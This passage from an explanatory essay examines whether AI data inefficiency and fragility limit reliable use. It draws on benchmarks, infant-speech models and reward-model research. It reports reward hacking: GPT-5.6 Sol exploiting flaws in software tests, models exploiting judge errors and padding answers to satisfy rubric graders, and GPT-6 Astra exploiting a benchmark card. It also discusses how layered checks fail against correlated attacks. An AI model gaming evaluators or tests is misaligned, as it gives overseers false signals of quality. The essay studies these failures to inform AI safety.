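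Most of the successful entries have changed what the model has to predict. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide during training. Other strong entries combined this with ordinary next-word prediction. Presenting the text in order of difficulty has helped little. The 2026 round extends the challenge beyond English (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

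Although the amount of text is similar to what a child encounters, only 39% of it in the first round was similar in kind, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Grammar may be easier or harder to learn from written prose than from everyday conversation, and the comparison doesn't show which.

In a study published in Science in 2026, Uri Hasson's group at Princeton University recorded what 17 infants heard in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. The recordings produced 2,000 to 6,000 hours of transcribed speech per infant. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that would be 18 to 54 million words, roughly in line with Frank's estimate.

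Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, describes the experiment for the Russian science magazine N + 1. The group built a separate model for each of eight children, with no prior knowledge of language:

1. One part of the model divided the stream of speech into pieces of 20 milliseconds.
2. Another part learned to predict the next pieces from those before.
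3. The model went through the recordings day by day, in the order in which the child had heard them.
4. At the end of each simulated day, it went through that day's speech again, in imitation of what the brain does during sleep.

The models took about one simulated year to learn the sounds of English, then built up a vocabulary of several thousand words. Their vocabulary grew almost exactly as real children's does. When the researchers left out part of the recordings, the models learned far fewer words. Without the nightly repetition, the models had trouble learning words even from large amounts of speech.

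This is the closest match so far between a child's input and a model's, and the models did surprisingly well. But they received only sound, so they could not connect the word "cup" with a cup, and holding a conversation requires much more than recognising several thousand words. The Princeton result doesn't contradict Frank's remark about GPT-2, which was about producing sentences rather than learning words.

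### Learning after training

Everything so far concerns learning that changes a model's weights, but a trained model can also learn while in use, from its context or from notes it has written. Someone who starts a new job brings years of earlier learning, so the fair comparison is with a trained model.

The research group Epoch AI built a test for this around Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision is only a small handicap. In the test, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times. The first eight games are practice, and its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of the last two. The model gets the rules but has to discover the objectives.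 When its context fills up, a summary replaces the older material, so it has to keep notes to retain details.

In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement in up to 30 games, and all scored far below an experienced player's score of 20.

Much of the trouble was basic tactics. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 from random play. The models also kept choosing similar decks, though they had 32 broad types to choose from and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. A written strategy guide gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking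 was not the only problem. (A later, more detailed guide helped more.)

Later models did better. Epoch AI separates learning from initial skill by subtracting a model's score when it gets only two games from its score after ten. In July 2026 this difference was zero or negative. By October, it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and 2 to 3 for other frontier models. Epoch AI attributes the change to better notes.

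Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let a player bypass much of what the test was meant to measure. The best human player had also found the trick, but other models had used the card without finding it. I would count finding it as learning, though it is weak evidence of the steadier improvement that comes from managing damage and planning routes.

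Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 of them finished. Since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person. Comparing improvement is harder because people can't forget the game and start again with only two attempts. Epoch AI instead measured people's gains from their first two games to their last two. People knew that the early games didn't count, which may inflate their gains, although they seemed to be trying. Models also stopped benefiting from practice fairly early. Up to September, extending a run from 10 games to 18 had little effect.

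Two other tests support the view that learning in use is improving quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. ByteDance Seed's EdgeBench gives AI agents feedback as they work on tasks that each run for at least 12 hours. The accompanying paper, *EdgeBench* (2026), estimates that these tasks would take human experts 57 hours on average, and reports that the speed at which agents improve doubles about every three months from one generation to the next.

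### What remains of the gap

The million-to-one ratio between the data used by models and people is a poor measure of how efficiently models learn, because it compares learners with different knowledge and starting points. The gap between people and models almost disappears on the BabyLM grammar tests, and it has shrunk within months for learning an unfamiliar game.

The gap between how much data people and models need remains large for skills that a model has to acquire through training. A person who gets better at a board game keeps the improvement and carries it over to similar games. When Opus 5.5 gets better at a game by using notes, its weights stay the same, so a new copy without the notes is a beginner again. Building the skill into the weights still tends to take the hundreds of experts and thousands of attempts that Dwarkesh describes.

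Optimists reply that the missing techniques already exist in some form: learned models of the world to practise in, replay of past experience, and synthetic data. Yang and colleagues (2025), for instance, trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set. Adding these to the training data produced up to about 60% of the improvement on question answering that 20 times as much real text would have produced. Such methods mostly improve data efficiency by using more computation. It is reasonable to guess that they can close the whole gap, but no one has shown this by combining them in a general system.

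Larger models alone are unlikely to be enough, because the fitted scaling laws imply that increasing model size can reduce the data needed by a factor of about eight at most. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that this limit applies only to the way developers train networks now. The proposal is to train a network with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered data set, using very large weight updates and relatively few steps. The network would perform badly until near the end of training and memorise little, but would then generalise much as people do. Gwern also predicts that it would be immune to adversarial attacks, which would mean that adversarial vulnerability and data inefficiency have the same cause.

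Gwern labels the idea speculative and rates it "unlikely" to be right. The closest evidence is discouraging. Kim and colleagues combined larger models with much stronger regularisation, and even their extrapolation to infinite model size reduced the data needed by only a factor of 2.3. However, their models were thousands of times smaller than the ones Gwern has in mind and were trained with a different recipe, so the proposal is still untested.

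## Whether the two problems limit the reliable use of AI

A weakness can limit an AI system's capability, meaning how well it does a task on average, or its dependability, meaning whether it succeeds consistently and fails only in ways people can foresee. A research assistant that is right 90% of the time is useful, but a power grid controller with that record would be unacceptable. The argument that poor robustness and high data needs hold AI back is mostly about dependability.

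### Training against a fragile evaluator

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When no simple rule can check an answer, the evaluator is often another trained model, such as a reward model, which learns to predict human preferences. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this makes robustness a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend:

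1. Most alignment methods use trained models to score or check the main system.
2. Those models, like all current ones, make mistakes that an attacker can find.
3. Training the main system for a high score is a search for high-scoring outputs, and some outputs score high only by mistake.
4. The main system will therefore tend to learn to exploit the evaluator instead of doing what its developers wanted.

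The training algorithm can exploit an evaluator's weaknesses without any human attacker. FAR.AI rates this risk as high when the system is trained on the evaluator's score, and as low to medium when the system only copies demonstrations or when the checking tool is not used in training. These ratings are subjective, as are its estimates of a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will.

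*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the third premise with a model that gives one of three answers. The evaluator's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

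This evaluator looks fine in ordinary use because it ranks A above B and rarely has to score C. Suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A little of this optimisation helps, raising average quality from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four. More of it lowers quality, to 0.81 with ten draws and 0.47 with 100, because a large sample almost always contains C, which the evaluator wrongly scores highest.

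Some evaluator errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly. Wrongly rewarding an answer also does harm only if the main system produces that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven other models as judges. They first taught it to occasionally give 14 kinds of worthless answer, some of which the judges accepted as correct. The model learned to exploit a judge's mistake in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. On hard problems, a worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforced it strongly. No exploitation occurred in three runs without the planted answers, or in any run with the judge that almost never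 made such mistakes.

The first mistake that training exploited was always the one with the highest product of how often the model made it and how often the judge accepted it. A judge's average accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

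The premise therefore holds only if the system comes across the mistake often enough, which stronger models may be more likely to do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in its software tests, or breaking their rules, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

### A grader for medical answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured exploitation on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover. A grader model judged which points the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of points met. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical points, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

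Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of the grader's newly credited points that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the apparent new gains in medicine were false. In a typical mistake, the grader credited an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

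A more robust grader can't fix a rubric that incompletely describes a good answer, even though the results so far suggest that a better evaluator mostly solves the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so even a perfectly robust grader would have rewarded the same padding.

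All the judges were language models, and the team trained only one model per setup. Still, the pattern also appears in law. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered a legal model's accuracy by 43 percentage points while adding citations and legal jargon to its answers.

Developers can also make the evaluator more robust. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a model to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. This reduced exploitation of the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on fresh human feedback also slows exploitation, though each round helps less than the last.

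FAR.AI's argument thus holds for strong optimisation against a weak evaluator, but a fragile evaluator doesn't always ruin the result. A developer can stop training early or use a better grader. Both remedies normally need a more trustworthy judge than the one used in training, which becomes a problem once models do work that people can't assess. Mahmoud and colleagues found a partial substitute, which is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to its answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. This comparison indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the panel's, but it can't reveal a bad rubric.

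### Engineering systems that may fail once in a million times

*Robustness of deep neural networks in engineering systems* (2026), a review by Jin, Chen and colleagues in the journal of China's National Natural Science Foundation, calls a "robustness gap" one of the key bottlenecks for AI in engineering. They write that 95% accuracy is excellent in ordinary applications, but aerospace and self-driving cars often need more than 99.9999%, which means over 50,000 times fewer errors. They conclude that engineers can't yet trust neural networks widely where safety is at stake, because small disturbances can make the networks fail.

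Power grid operators, for example, increasingly use neural networks for forecasting, control and fault diagnosis. A network that misreads manipulated or abnormal data could damage equipment or, because one failure can set off others, contribute to a blackout. One remedy is to penalise predictions during training if they violate Kirchhoff's current law, the physical law that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. This helps against common disturbances, but most such physical constraints rest on simplified models that don't capture everything a grid does.

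This argument is weakest where it moves from the network to the system around it. The target of one failure in a million applies to the whole system, and engineers routinely build dependable systems from less dependable parts by adding limits, backups and safe modes. Jin and colleagues themselves describe a car that detects when a snowstorm is beyond its abilities and parks. Such a car doesn't have to drive well in snow, but it does have to detect its limits reliably. If a neural network makes that judgement too, the original problem remains, though it is smaller.

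Reliability is also hard to establish by testing. By the formula from the medical cut-off example, (1/α) ln(1/δ), engineers need about 3 million independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million uses. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those tested, not to attacks or unfamiliar weather. Traditional engineering also relies on formal proofs and certification, whereas safety assessments of neural networks mostly rely on finite test sets.

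### Uses without an attacker, and layered safeguards

One reply is that many uses of AI face no attacker. Nobody gains by altering the photographs that someone sorts on a phone, so only the ordinary error rate matters there. This reply assumes that no one has a motive to cause failures, even once the same model controls money or equipment. It also assumes that the changes an attacker would make never occur naturally. Jin and colleagues cite experiments in which sunlight, headlights or torches caused high rates of misreading when they lit traffic signs in particular ways. The experimenters chose the lighting, so the results show that natural-looking failures exist but not that drivers would meet them often. The reply is reasonable for low-stakes uses, but it doesn't answer the evaluator argument, in which the attacker comes from training itself.

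Another reply is that several imperfect safeguards may be enough even if the model itself is not robust. FAR.AI largely agrees, and prefers this approach to making every model robust. It recommends using several different kinds of checks, keeping them separate from the main system and, where possible, not using them to train it.

How much layers of defense help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% do. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the figure for three similar networks is probably closer to 10%. A fixed rule, a human reviewer and a network have less in common, so they probably miss fewer of the same attacks.

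Layers also help only if someone acts on the warnings. FAR.AI expects developers to be reluctant to abandon an expensive system over one failed check. They would more likely adjust the training and try again, which gives the system many chances to pass by mistake. If the chance of a false pass is 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one in 100 independent attempts is almost 10%. Some small part of the layered setup also still has to be trustworthy, though securing a small part is easier than securing everything.

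### Where examples are rare

The argument from data runs as follows:

1. Current models need many examples of each skill.
2. Some situations are so rare that the training data contain few examples of them.
3. Skills learned elsewhere carry over to those situations only in part.
4. Models are therefore least reliable in rare situations.

Driving illustrates the second premise. In the 200 million miles or so that Waymo's cars have driven, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles would have occurred about 20 times. Two unrelated conditions that each affect one mile in 10,000 coincide once in 100 million miles, so the cars would have met that combination about twice. Researchers have built data sets of fog, rain and snow, but Jin and colleagues report that most defences for driving systems target one kind of attack or disturbance and offer little assurance for rare combinations. They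 describe the same weakness in factories, where inspection models perform poorly on unknown defects or when changing light and vibration occur together.

This argument is expert assessment, and the review doesn't compare failure rates in common and rare conditions, which would test it directly. The third premise is the most open to challenge, because a car that brakes for anything it can't identify doesn't need examples of every object that might fall off a lorry, and simulation can supply situations that rarely occur on the road.

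In robotics, scarce data also limits capability. According to Dwarkesh, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to carry out complex, open-ended tasks with one. As with driving, the comparison is uneven because the person has earlier experience, but robot makers face the same practical problem either way.

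### Spreading the cost of training

Dwarkesh also argues that inefficient learning may not matter much commercially, because a developer can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never finish, but a model can do it and only has to do it once. Many office tasks are common enough for developers to recover the cost of training.

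The reply assumes that a skill is in demand often enough to repay the cost of teaching it. Suppose teaching a skill costs $10 million and each use earns $1. A task requested a million times a day would repay this in ten days, but one requested 1,000 times a year would take 10,000 years. Rare tasks can together make up a large share of a job, even if none is worth teaching separately. Dwarkesh accepts a version of this objection. Some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from the training data every day, so Dwarkesh would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

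Developers also can't buy examples of events that have hardly ever happened. And the reply is about profit, not reliability, which was the subject of the original argument. A product can earn a lot even if it fails on unusual cases, as long as its users catch the failures or can tolerate them.

### Having AI find a better learner

A more ambitious reply is that AI will remove the data problem. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects this to happen in three stages. AI systems first match people at AI research. They then speed up that research inside data centres, without much new data from outside, until they find a learning method at least as data-efficient as a person. Finally, they use that method to learn ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience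 to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year.

The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero method can train a network for either game. Transformers, first built for text, also work for images and sound. A learning method discovered on digital tasks could therefore work on real jobs, even if the networks it produced during the research could not do those jobs.

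AlphaZero is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could generate unlimited practice from the exact rules of each game, and few jobs can be simulated perfectly. A data-efficient learner could also still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Forethought also warns that the first stage may stall for lack of data, because there is plenty of computer code to learn from but little that demonstrates good judgement about what to research. It adds that AI systems would later have to work with methods they had just invented, without the millions of articles, tutorials and programs from which models learned today's methods. Forethought expects data problems to slow the second stage but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. This estimate is a judgement, and Forethought is more confident about what happens after AI matches human researchers than about how soon it will match them.

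Evidence on the first stage is mixed. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The gain between the two models is large, but the task has an exact measure of success.

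Judgement is harder to train because nobody can score it automatically. METR tested it for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. It also cites another METR study, which estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI can evidently speed up research considerably before it can replace researchers. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

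### Real work at the end of 2026

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch AI tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither these nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

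Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 to be close to the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are no longer due to simple errors or hallucinations. These assessments are compatible because a model can do expert work on most parts of a job and still be unable to take over the whole job. They are also evidence against any strong claim that data inefficiency limits capability in office work, where examples are plentiful.

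The dependability of AI models has lagged behind their capability. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete with a given chance of success (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes figures for GPT-5 in 2025 of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% chance but only 25 minutes at 80%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined the difference more closely in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average over tasks of

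$$(2p-1)^2,$$

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Consider two models that both succeed 80% of the time. If one always solves the same four fifths of the tasks, its consistency is 1, and users can learn what to give it. If the other has an 80% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.36, and users never know which result to check.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on a test of general research tasks. Newer models handled technical faults well, broke rules less often and gave better estimates of their average accuracy. But rewording the instructions still changed many models' results, and newer models weren't consistently better at telling their successes from their failures. The study covers only two benchmarks. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which may do better.

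It also included no attackers, so an attack can't explain why repeated runs of identical tasks gave inconsistent results. A shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain this either. Solving both problems might therefore still leave models less dependable than their average scores suggest.

How much unreliability matters depends on whether someone checks the AI's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant but is a poor choice for issuing refunds without supervision.
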